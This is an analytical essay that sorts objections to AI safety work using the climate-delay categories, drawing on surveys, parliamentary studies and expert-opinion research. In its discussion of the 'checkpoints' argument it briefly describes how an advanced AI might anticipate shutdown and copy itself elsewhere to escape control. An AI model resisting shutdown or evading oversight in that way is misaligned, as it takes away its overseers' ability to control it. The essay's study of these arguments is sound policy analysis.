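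Rhodes and Kulin partly solved this problem in their May 2024 American survey, which used 48 statements, an average of four for each argument. They explained their method in *Quantifying discourses of climate delay in public opinion*, an outline of the project from when it had 36 statements. They took the core wording from Lamb's supplementary material and wrote alternatives that brought out other sides of each argument.

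Rhodes and Kulin described the results for general readers in DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial*. Three beliefs stood out for their association with lower support for climate policy or government action: whataboutism, "no sticks, just carrots" and the appeal to social justice. Technological optimism and a belief in individual responsibility were associated with higher support. Rhodes and Kulin suggest that technological optimists may see public investment as necessary to speed up innovation.

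A belief's popularity was a poor predictor of whether it was associated with opposition. Only about a third of respondents accepted whataboutism, which Rhodes and Kulin call the most influential argument, while a majority were technological optimists. A campaign that targeted the most popular beliefs might therefore spend its money trying to persuade people who already support it.

These results are correlations. In the DeSmog article, Rhodes and Kulin write that framing climate policy as a threat to social justice "significantly reduced support" for government action, and that some arguments "consistently weaken" it, but the summary of their academic paper reports only a statistical relationship. The survey measured beliefs and policy preferences at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Hearing that a carbon tax hurts the poor may turn people against the tax, but people who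 already oppose it, perhaps because their party does, may pick up the argument afterwards. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the argument to randomly chosen people and compare them with others who had not seen it.

People who accept the "no sticks, just carrots" argument believe that only voluntary measures are acceptable, so they will oppose compulsory ones more or less by definition. A correlation between that belief and opposition to regulation is therefore very weak evidence that the argument persuades people.

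The same caution applies to the encouraging results. Technological optimists supported more climate policy, but making people more optimistic about technology wouldn't necessarily increase their support. It might make some of them complacent.

Evidence from Europe also shows that people who want action can hold these beliefs. In *Delay Means Death*, people who agreed more with delay arguments were, on average, less distressed about the climate and more inclined to deny that it is changing. Yet people who accepted climate change and worried about it also held some of these beliefs. Cardiff University's *Climate inaction undermines public support for lifestyle changes* (2024) describes research in which members of the British public strongly supported low-carbon lifestyles but doubted that a low-carbon future was possible. Over six two-day workshops, they gave reasons for inaction that resembled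 all four of Lamb's groups. Many were explaining why they expected to be disappointed, and the label "surrender" would badly misdescribe what they hoped for.

### The same arguments from both sides of a parliament

Politicians' speeches provide another check, because their position on a bill is usually public. *From denial to delay* (Pringle and Robbins, 2022) applied Lamb's scheme to debates in the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, and media coverage of the 2021 Climate Action Bill. Every party used delay arguments, including those that argued for the bill. According to the figures quoted in *The Psychology of Climate Delay*, 44% of the classified material stressed the downsides of action, 41% promoted non-transformative solutions, 13% redirected responsibility and 2% amounted to surrender. The most frequent arguments were the appeal to social justice and "all talk, little action".

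Supporters of a climate bill can end up making the social justice argument. In Sinn Féin's *Fairness must be at the heart of new climate approach* (2021), Darren O'Rourke, the opposition party's climate spokesperson, welcomed the bill as a landmark, promised to help strengthen it and insisted that climate action must be fair. In a June 2021 debate published by the Oireachtas (2021), the Irish parliament, a deputy proposing amendments to write a fair transition into the law accused successive governments of choosing "punitive measures which hurt the most vulnerable".

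Two years later, after a report recommended fewer farm animals, the independent deputy Michael Fitzmaurice compared such a reduction to the "ethnic cleansing" of farming communities. Kelly, McNally and Stephens (2024), in *Climate Obstruction in Ireland*, classify this as an appeal to social justice too. A count of such appeals would group Fitzmaurice, who was attacking a means of meeting the emissions targets, with O'Rourke, who wanted a stronger law.

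The amount of delay talk also doesn't show how a bill will fare. The Irish bill became law, and the country committed itself to cutting emissions by 51% between 2018 and 2030. Kelly and colleagues report that farming groups then lobbied heavily against their share of the cuts, and that a proposed target of 30% for agriculture became 25%. Pringle and Robbins also discuss how delay arguments influenced later disputes over carrying out the law, so an argument that did not stop a bill may still help to weaken it. But when the Irish government explained its slow progress in 2022, it blamed a shortage of capacity in the public sector, long consultations and the complexity of the work, which better arguments in the Dáil would not have fixed.

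In Finland the arguments divided along party lines. Toiviainen's (2024) master's thesis on the Finnish parliament between 2019 and 2023, *Ilmastotoimien viivyttely- ja vastustuspuhe Suomen eduskunnassa*, identified 194 statements of delay or opposition in 78 speeches. All came from members of right-wing populist or centre-right parties. The contrast with Ireland may reflect a difference in politics, but it may also come from the method. Toiviainen set out to study how politicians justify delaying or opposing climate action. A search for opposition will leave out a supporter's worries about fairness, which a search for a type of argument would include. It helps to check which kind of search the researchers did before comparing two such counts.

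Toiviainen also had to add categories. Finnish politicians argued that the country should put secure supplies of essential goods and energy first (31 statements), that climate policy was unrealistic or ideological, and that a more urgent crisis should take priority. The German researchers suspected that the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and rising living costs had produced arguments missing from a list drawn up in 2020. A list of objections to AI safety work would probably need revising even sooner.

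Some findings were similar across legislatures. Arguments about the harm done by climate policy were the most common kind in Ireland and Finland. They were also the most common in *State-level climate obstruction and discourses of climate delay* (2025), a study of hearings on two energy bills in Arizona, where electricity companies and their allies made many of them. The Finnish and Arizona studies each had a single researcher, so other people might have classified the same speeches differently.

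### Recording the category and the position separately

The practical lesson is to find out what a person wants done as well as which argument they make. In a survey, this means asking about specific policies as well as beliefs; in a parliament, checking votes and amendments. In conversation, it is usually enough to ask, "What would you support instead?"

Someone who argues that technical research will make advanced AI controllable is making a form of the technological optimism argument. They may conclude that governments should leave developers alone, or that governments should fund far more of the research. The climate surveys cannot show which conclusion is more common, because the link between a belief and support for action has to be measured separately for each subject. Until someone measures it for AI, counting everyone who makes this argument as an opponent of AI safety work would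 be a mistake.

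## Sorting common objections to AI safety work into the categories

Several lists of objections to AI safety work exist. Their compilers mostly wanted to answer people who doubt the danger, so the lists contain few arguments from people who accept the danger but oppose a particular response. The climate categories are most useful for classifying those arguments.

### Existing lists of objections

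In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted about 35 objections into six groups: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical group is the largest, with 13 entries, including the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that people can always turn an AI off. His list does not include rivalry with China or the fear that safety rules will concentrate power. The main objection about the downsides of safety work is that it slows research.

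Calling a group of objections "biased" prejudges some of them. One is the claim that most AI researchers are not worried, which could be checked with a survey regardless of the speaker's motive.

Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who noticed three reactions when explaining the risk to technical audiences. Some people deny that the problem is real. Others propose an instant solution, such as putting the AI in a box. Others accept the problem but argue against working on it, saying that it is unsolvable, that something else matters more, or that it is best not to mention it. Russell calls this third reaction deflection, and it is the closest of the three to a delay argument.

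In 2023 Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy published a longer survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, which groups objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". One heading is "Crux of Time Illusion". This grouping has the same weakness as the search for reasoning errors in climate claims that found one every time. If every category is a type of mistake, a correct objection doesn't fit in any of them.

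Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) were more careful in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They took three arguments that were common in the media but rare in academic journals, wrote each out as premises and a conclusion, examined every premise, and found all three arguments inadequate. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, but the paper's method makes its reasoning easy to check.

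### Objections that deny the danger

Someone who says that AGI is far off may think it will never arrive, or not for centuries, which amounts to denying the risk. Or they may think the danger is real but can wait, which is a delay argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and followed Yampolskiy in treating it as a view about priorities. It helps to ask when the person expects AGI and what they would want done if it came sooner.

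The best case for waiting is that safety research is wasted if nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman compared it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that good safety methods may take longer to develop than AGI, and that researchers already have AI systems to study. The second point makes Littman's comparison weaker now than it was in 2015.

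*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues instead that after 60 years AI had shown neither recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI) nor strategic misalignment, so people should lower their estimates of how likely a near-term catastrophe is. This reasoning is legitimate, but it relies on what AI had not done by late 2025, so anyone who uses it has to keep checking whether AI has since shown either one.

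The claim that "we can switch it off" belongs to what Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, let it run without their help, gave it access to weapons and then failed to shut it down, and people could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the argument as "don't build one."

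Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unreliable. A system that plans better than people would expect an attempt to shut it down and might already have copied itself elsewhere. This reply assumes that better planning is enough to overcome the system's physical dependence on people, which is part of what the critics dispute. The earliest checkpoint is more promising, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and then agree to stop, and no leading AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

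The checkpoints argument can also support safety work such as regular shutdown tests, because if people are relying on an off switch, someone has to make sure it works. A speaker who instead concludes that there is nothing to worry about is denying the danger.

### Matching the twelve climate arguments to AI

The table below matches each of the twelve arguments that Lamb and colleagues describe to an objection to AI safety work. The matches are a new proposal that nobody has tested. The examples show what each objection can sound like and do not imply that the speaker wants delay. Two of the examples are invented, and three date from 2023 or 2024.

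The other examples come from four sources. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, "accelerationists" who want it developed as fast as possible, and critics who focus on present harms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, quotes several heads of AI companies. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports on a summit in February 2025. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text of the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed in November 2026.

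| Climate argument | Objection to AI safety work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | The danger comes from users, so leave developers alone | Noel Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" (2023) |
| Whataboutism | Another country or developer is the bigger danger | Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a Californian bill on the largest models overlooked smaller ones (2024) |
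| The "free rider" excuse | If we slow down, China will take the lead | Accelerationists see regulation as "a threat to innovation and geopolitical advantage", according to Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) |
| Technological optimism | Better AI will solve the problems AI creates, including alignment | Demis Hassabis said the gains from AI would "far outweigh the energy costs" (2025) |
| Fossil fuel solutionism | A careful company must stay in the lead | Invented: "If we stop, someone less careful will build it." |
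| All talk, little action | The companies have already made commitments | Invented: "They signed the Paris Call, so we don't need a law." |
| No sticks, just carrots | Only voluntary measures are acceptable | The Paris Call asks developers to support outside testing "where appropriate" (2026) |
| Appeal to social justice | Rules burden start-ups and ordinary people | Newsom feared that the same bill would burden California's AI companies (2024) |
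| Appeal to well-being | Delay costs cures and prosperity | Vice President JD Vance expected "countless revolutionary applications", including in health care (2025) |
| Policy perfectionism | Wait for a better law, such as a single national one | Britain refused to sign a declaration that lacked "practical clarity" (2025) |
| Change is impossible | Nobody can stop AI | Sam Altman: "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (2025) |
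| Doomism | It is too late to govern AI | Some critics think "governance is futile", according to Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) |

### Whose responsibility is it?

People who blame users have a reasonable point, because the same model can help a doctor or a poisoner, and a rule against poisoning restricts neither the doctor nor the research that produced the model. Swoboda and colleagues analyse a broader version, the argument from human frailty. Its premise is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or malice. Since societies already have good reasons to reduce those failings, the argument goes, they need not spend much on studying an AI takeover.

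Swoboda and colleagues reply that this argument is either incomplete or trivial. It is incomplete because many researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If a defender counts that as a human failing too, then every technological disaster is due to human failings, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter may also require studying a takeover.

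Blaming users becomes a delay argument when the speaker uses it to excuse developers from things only they can do, such as testing a model before its release. The fair version of the argument holds each party responsible for what it controls, which is roughly the principle in the Paris Call.

The China argument has two forms that are easy to confuse. Forum Vies Mobiles' *Twelve discourses of climate delay in the transport sector* gives an example from Leeds, where the city council defended expanding its airport. The council used whataboutism when it pointed out that the airport had only 1.4% of Britain's air travel. It used the free rider argument when it warned that other airports were expanding, so holding back would damage the local economy. Similarly, "Chinese companies are less careful than ours" is whataboutism, and "China will overtake us if we slow down" is the free rider argument.

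The free rider argument is stronger for AI than for the climate. When one country burns less coal, warming is slightly lower whatever its neighbours do. But if the danger comes from the first uncontrolled superintelligence, a country that slows down alone may only change who builds it. Slowing down might even increase the risk if that country's developers were more careful than their rivals. Someone can also worry more about an authoritarian government gaining a decisive technological lead than about AI escaping control.

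There are two good replies. If nobody can control such a system, being first to build it protects no one. Many safety measures also hardly slow development. Reporting serious incidents takes little time, and protecting models from theft would help a country keep its lead. Someone who cites China against every measure, including these, is making a delay argument.

The argument also depends on whether China would accept limits, and the evidence on that changed in autumn 2026. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while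 China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

China therefore no longer refuses to discuss the subject. But the talks don't show that either government would accept a limit on its own developers, or that the other could verify compliance. Someone who sincerely opposes slowing down unilaterally should be able to say which limits they would support if China accepted them too.

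### Are stronger measures necessary?

Researchers hope to use AI to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. This is sensible, since there may be more work than people can do alone. It becomes an argument for delay when someone assumes the help will arrive before the danger, or relies on an AI system that nobody has yet made trustworthy.

A coder could easily misclassify one statement that Müller and Spielkamp quote. In it, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe "one tempting plan", which is to make a superintelligent AI safe and then rely on it to solve other problems. Taken alone, this sounds like pure technological optimism, but MacAskill and Moorhouse go on to warn that some challenges will come before superintelligence can help, and that work on some solutions must start well in advance.

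Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was talking about energy. Müller and Spielkamp ask what happens if the promised clean power arrives too late, or if AI reduces energy use but not the strain on local water supplies. The same questions apply to the hope that AI will solve alignment, since its solution could also arrive too late or cover only part of the problem.

The argument that a careful company should build advanced AI is also better than its climate equivalent. If others are going to build advanced AI anyway, a cautious developer at the front can study the most capable models and show that precautions are affordable. An oil company adds to warming with every barrel it sells, whereas a careful AI company might reduce the total risk. That depends on how much its success makes its rivals hurry. The argument becomes an argument for delay when the company uses its good character as a reason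 to avoid outside checks. A listener can ask which rules the company would accept for itself as well as for its competitors.

#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call shows why labelling a document by its tone is a mistake. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussions.

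Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut down the models they control. Their commitment to outside testing is much weaker, because they will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company could therefore do nothing new and say it had kept its promise. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considered it too weak.

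But the signatories called for a clear regulatory framework, promised to comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, and wanted the law to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. They did not say that voluntary measures are enough, and an advocate of regulation could agree with everything they did say.

It is also reasonable to start with a voluntary agreement. Governments can reach one faster than a treaty, and companies and officials may learn from it what a workable law should contain. But someone who later cites the Paris Call as a reason not to pass a law is making a delay argument. It is "all talk, little action" if they say that existing promises are sufficient, and "no sticks, just carrots" if they would reject compulsory rules however badly the promises worked.

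### Are the costs worth it?

Vance told the February 2025 summit that over-regulation could hold the AI industry back, ITPro reported. Caution can do serious harm. If AI produces a cure a year later than it could have, people will die in that year, and most of them will never be mentioned in a debate about regulation. The fact that a technology company also benefits from this argument is not a reason to dismiss it.

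Lamb and colleagues proposed judging arguments about the costs of climate policy by whether the speaker also counts the benefits of acting, and the same test works well for AI. It also matters which safety measure the speaker has in mind. A halt to all AI development could delay medical research for years, but a few weeks of testing for the largest general models might not affect a specialised drug-design tool.

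The objection that safety rules hurt start-ups is based on fixed costs. A test that costs every developer the same amount takes a much larger share of a small firm's budget, so a law meant to restrain large companies may protect them from competition. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small firms or paying for their tests. Speakers are raising the objection honestly if they would accept such a change, but they are making a delay argument if they keep citing start-ups against a rule that exempts them.

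Newsom combined several of these arguments in his 2024 veto. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he worried about the burden on companies and about innovation in a competitive world, but also complained that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be equally dangerous. These two complaints are hard to satisfy together, because covering smaller models would burden more companies. They could be consistent if Newsom wanted rules based on how people use a model rather than on its size. He did not reject all AI regulation, since he signed several bills on deepfakes the same month.

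The argument for waiting for one national law fits policy perfectionism less neatly, because policy perfectionism rests on a fear of losing public support. A person who objects to different rules in every state may not have that fear, and may just think that 50 sets of requirements would cost a lot without making anyone safer. It is fair to ask whether they support a particular national bill, and what should happen in the meantime. If they want to cancel state laws now and can't name a replacement, their position delays action on AI risk.

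A government's later actions can help classify its objection. In February 2025, Britain refused to sign the summit's agreement, objecting that it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not address national security. The Dutch government lists Britain among the signatories of the 2026 Paris Call, which covers dangerous misuse, loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents. This suggests that Britain's earlier objection was to the content of the agreement, although the Paris Call is not very demanding.

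### Is it still possible?

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can stop AI. The knowledge is widespread, many organisations are competing, and governments would struggle to verify a ban. Müller and Spielkamp object that people often begin by giving AGI some probability and end by treating it as a certainty that policy has to accommodate. They cite Altman's confidence about building AGI as an example. Altman claimed only to know how to build it, though, and people can still decide not to.

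MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more carefully that current trends would have to nearly stop for life to continue as usual. This is a forecast of what will happen if nobody interferes. It becomes an argument for surrender only if someone adds, without giving a reason, that interference can't work.

Despair also has a different meaning in AI debates. Someone who believes that climate catastrophe is certain may see nothing left to do except adapt, while someone who believes that nobody can make superintelligence safe has an obvious reason to oppose building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the groups that Oldenburg and Papyshev studied, predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and it wants countries to halt or strictly regulate development. Coding that prediction as doomism would count some of the strongest supporters of action as opponents.

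The table's example of doomism is open to doubt for a similar reason. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that some critics of AI see its harms as too deeply embedded to govern. But they also say that the same school of thought favours regulation and has influenced the EU's AI Act.

### Objections that fit none of the categories

Some people fear that safety measures will concentrate power. A licensing system might leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, and a strong regulator might use its powers for surveillance or censorship. People who raise this objection are usually comparing the danger of uncontrolled AI with the danger of people having too much control over it, although the objection resembles an argument about the downsides of acting. They may want far-reaching action, such as public ownership or tougher competition law. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a related complaint that some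 people who fear extinction favour government by experts at the expense of wider democratic debate. The objection about concentrated power should have its own category, because it is a delay argument only if the speaker opposes every way of limiting the risk, including those that spread power more widely.

*AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety work could make a catastrophe worse. The argument assumes that every advanced AI will eventually fail, and that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail. If safety work keeps a system running and growing for longer, the system will be more dangerous when it fails. The argument no longer holds if safety work can prevent failure altogether or gives people time to learn from small accidents. It fits none of the climate categories, since the speaker fully accepts the danger and opposes safety work for that reason.

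Other objections reflect different values. Yampolskiy's list includes "Let the Smarter Beings Win", and *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments made on podcasts, found the view that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a disease. Estimates of the probability of extinction will not settle that disagreement. The same study found a speaker who attributed talk of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status, a claim about the people giving the warning that doesn't establish whether the warning is correct.

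### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A common objection is that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from harms that AI is already causing. In support of this objection, *Humanity in the Age of AI* quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. She told a conference in Lisbon in November 2025 that AI was already killing people, and blamed lost jobs, surveillance, false information and concentrated power.

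Lamb and colleagues have no category for the claim that another problem matters more, so the study of the Finnish parliament added one. People who make this claim often also accept the long-term risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers, but did not rule out a catastrophe.

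Müller and Spielkamp make the strongest version of the argument. They write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but that some methods of ranking risks will always put extinction first. If someone counts all the people who might ever live, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now. Human rights violations then look minor, although they might weaken the democratic institutions that humanity would need to handle advanced AI. Companies have reason to like this ranking, because research into a distant catastrophe does not threaten their current business. Müller and Spielkamp also cite large grants for alignment research and a fellowship that placed a specialist in the office of a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI.

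The evidence for this claim about institutions is mainly examples. Showing distraction would also require evidence that the money and the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues interpret the argument's supporters as blaming talk of extinction for four things: more hype and investment, the dominance of technology executives in policy debates, companies' focus on future risks, and politicians' focus on future AI. They found little evidence that it caused any of these. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in one year, for example, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They accept that priorities may sometimes conflict, since removing biased material from training data could help with discrimination but do little about extinction.

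#### An experimental test

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

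Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

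| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

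A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The other change is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A fall is what we would expect to see if distraction were occurring, and this one deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. It did not reappear in the larger third study, where the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A large drop is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

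The experiments measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines once, so they can't show what years of coverage do or how ministers and foundations divide their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects agendas, funding and regulation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in saying that Hoes checked the distraction claim and found it untrue. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

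The evidence about institutions is thin. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it had held steady or grown while concern about extinction rose, though they might have grown faster without that concern. Speakers at the February 2025 summit in Paris dismissed extinction as science fiction, but according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* they said little about current harms either. Investment took priority over both topics. One summit proves little, but it shows that dismissing extinction risk doesn't guarantee attention to current harms.

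A better test would track research budgets, regulators' staff and parliamentary time over several years. So far, warnings about extinction don't seem to make the public care less about present harms, but nobody knows how much they have changed what institutions do.

A person who wants stronger rules on discrimination or surveillance is not delaying action on AI, even if they think extinction gets too much attention. They may also support measures that address both present harms and catastrophic risks, such as independent testing and liability. Citing present harms becomes delay when someone does it to defeat a measure against catastrophe and then opposes action on those harms too.

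### Coding a passage

Consider this invented statement by a legislator:

> Losing control of advanced AI is a real danger. But if we make our companies test every model for months, China will overtake us and our start-ups will go under. The big companies promised in Paris to let outsiders test their models. Let's see how that works before we pass a law.

A coder can work through it in five steps.

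1. **Check whether the speaker accepts the risk.** This legislator does, so none of the statement is denial.
2. **Divide it into separate arguments.** There are three reasons for not passing a law yet: China, start-ups and the Paris Call.
3. **Classify each by the reason given.** The point about China is the free rider argument, because it concerns losing an advantage. It would be whataboutism if the legislator had said that Chinese models were more dangerous. The point about start-ups is about costs. The last is "all talk, little action", because it relies on an existing promise. It isn't "no sticks, just carrots", since the legislator may accept a law later.
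4. **Record what the speaker wants.** The legislator opposes compulsory testing now and has not ruled it out.
5. **Check the facts and what is missing.** Would the bill really require months of testing for every model? The companies promised to support outside testing only where appropriate, so the legislator has overstated the promise. The statement also leaves out the danger of waiting.

The passage has the form of a delay argument, but none of these steps reveals the legislator's motive. A good next question would be how long the trial should last and what result would justify a law. (Demands for more evidence need a closer look of their own.)

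### Measuring whether coders agree

Two people should code the same statements separately before anyone counts them. Suppose they sort 100 statements, each containing one argument, into three groups:

| | Coder B: responsibility | Coder B: costs | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: responsibility** | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| **Coder A: costs** | 8 | 28 | 4 | 40 |
| **Coder A: other** | 2 | 4 | 24 | 30 |
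| **Total** | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on the 20, 28 and 24 statements along the diagonal, so their observed agreement is 0.72. Some of this would happen by luck. Each coder chose "responsibility" 30% of the time, so two people choosing at random at those rates would both pick it for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the statements. Adding the other two groups gives the agreement expected by chance:

0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.34

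Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.72 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.38 / 0.66 ≈ 0.58

The correction matters most when one category is very common. If two coders each marked a random 90% of statements as "other", they would agree 82% of the time, and their kappa would be zero.

In the table, 16 of the 28 disagreements are between responsibility and costs. Arguments about China could easily cause these, because "we will lose our lead" describes both a rival's advantage and a cost to the economy. The coders might adopt a rule that any loss to a named rival counts as responsibility. If that settled all 16 cases and left the totals unchanged, observed agreement would rise to 0.88 and kappa to 0.54 / 0.66, or about 0.82. They should then test the rule on 100 new statements, because people who have just discussed a set of examples will naturally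 agree about those.

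## Finding out whether experts really disagree

Two coders can agree that a statement is a delay argument without knowing whether the statement is right. Climate researchers can accept this because they start from the settled scientific finding that people are warming the planet. Research on AI risk has no such finding. Someone who wants to wait before regulating AI may believe, as many AI researchers do, that a catastrophe is unlikely. Before calling an objection delay, it makes sense to find out what experts believe and which step of the argument for acting they dispute.

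### What climate scientists and AI researchers agree on

John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers for *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). About a third took a position on the cause of the warming, and 97% of those attributed it to people. Lynas, Houlton and Perry examined 3,000 more recent papers for *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) and found four that were skeptical.

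Both studies measured agreement about what causes climate change. Experts agree much less about how much damage to expect or which policies work best, and most delay arguments are about policy. Still, two people arguing over a carbon tax can usually assume that climate change is dangerous.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median researcher gave a 5% probability to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

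These researchers came closer to agreeing about what to do. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Many of those who think extinction is unlikely must therefore support more work on preventing it.

The numbers themselves are uncertain. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, which should be nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because many questions seemed to adopt the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that respondents gave similar answers to differently worded questions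 about such outcomes. That addresses the worry about a single odd question, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because every version mentioned extinction, and the mention alone could have raised all the estimates.

More recent figures come from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. The experts' view of the danger therefore depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve.

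So someone who puts the risk at 1% is not rejecting an established finding, but the claim that no serious researcher is worried is false. The spread of opinion also limits consensus messaging, which means telling people how many experts agree on a finding. An honest message about AI could report that most researchers want more safety research, but not that most expect a disaster.

### Which premises the two sides dispute

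Experts may reach opposite conclusions because they expect different things to happen or because they want different things. Evidence can help resolve the first kind of disagreement but rarely the second. In *Why They Disagree* (September 2026 version), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to separate the two. They went through nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026 and collected 1,943 conclusions that guests had drawn about AI's risks and effects.

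Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately identified each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the results and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types and added any that a guest seemed to rely on without stating. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one of these unstated premises.

There were 209 conclusions about extinction risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which made 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of these pairs. They then looked for the specific claims on which the two arguments conflicted, and marked a conflict as a root if it did not depend on any other conflict between the same two people.

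| Type of premise | Example | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | Controlling AI forever means building a "perpetual safety machine" | 4.1% | 5.5% |

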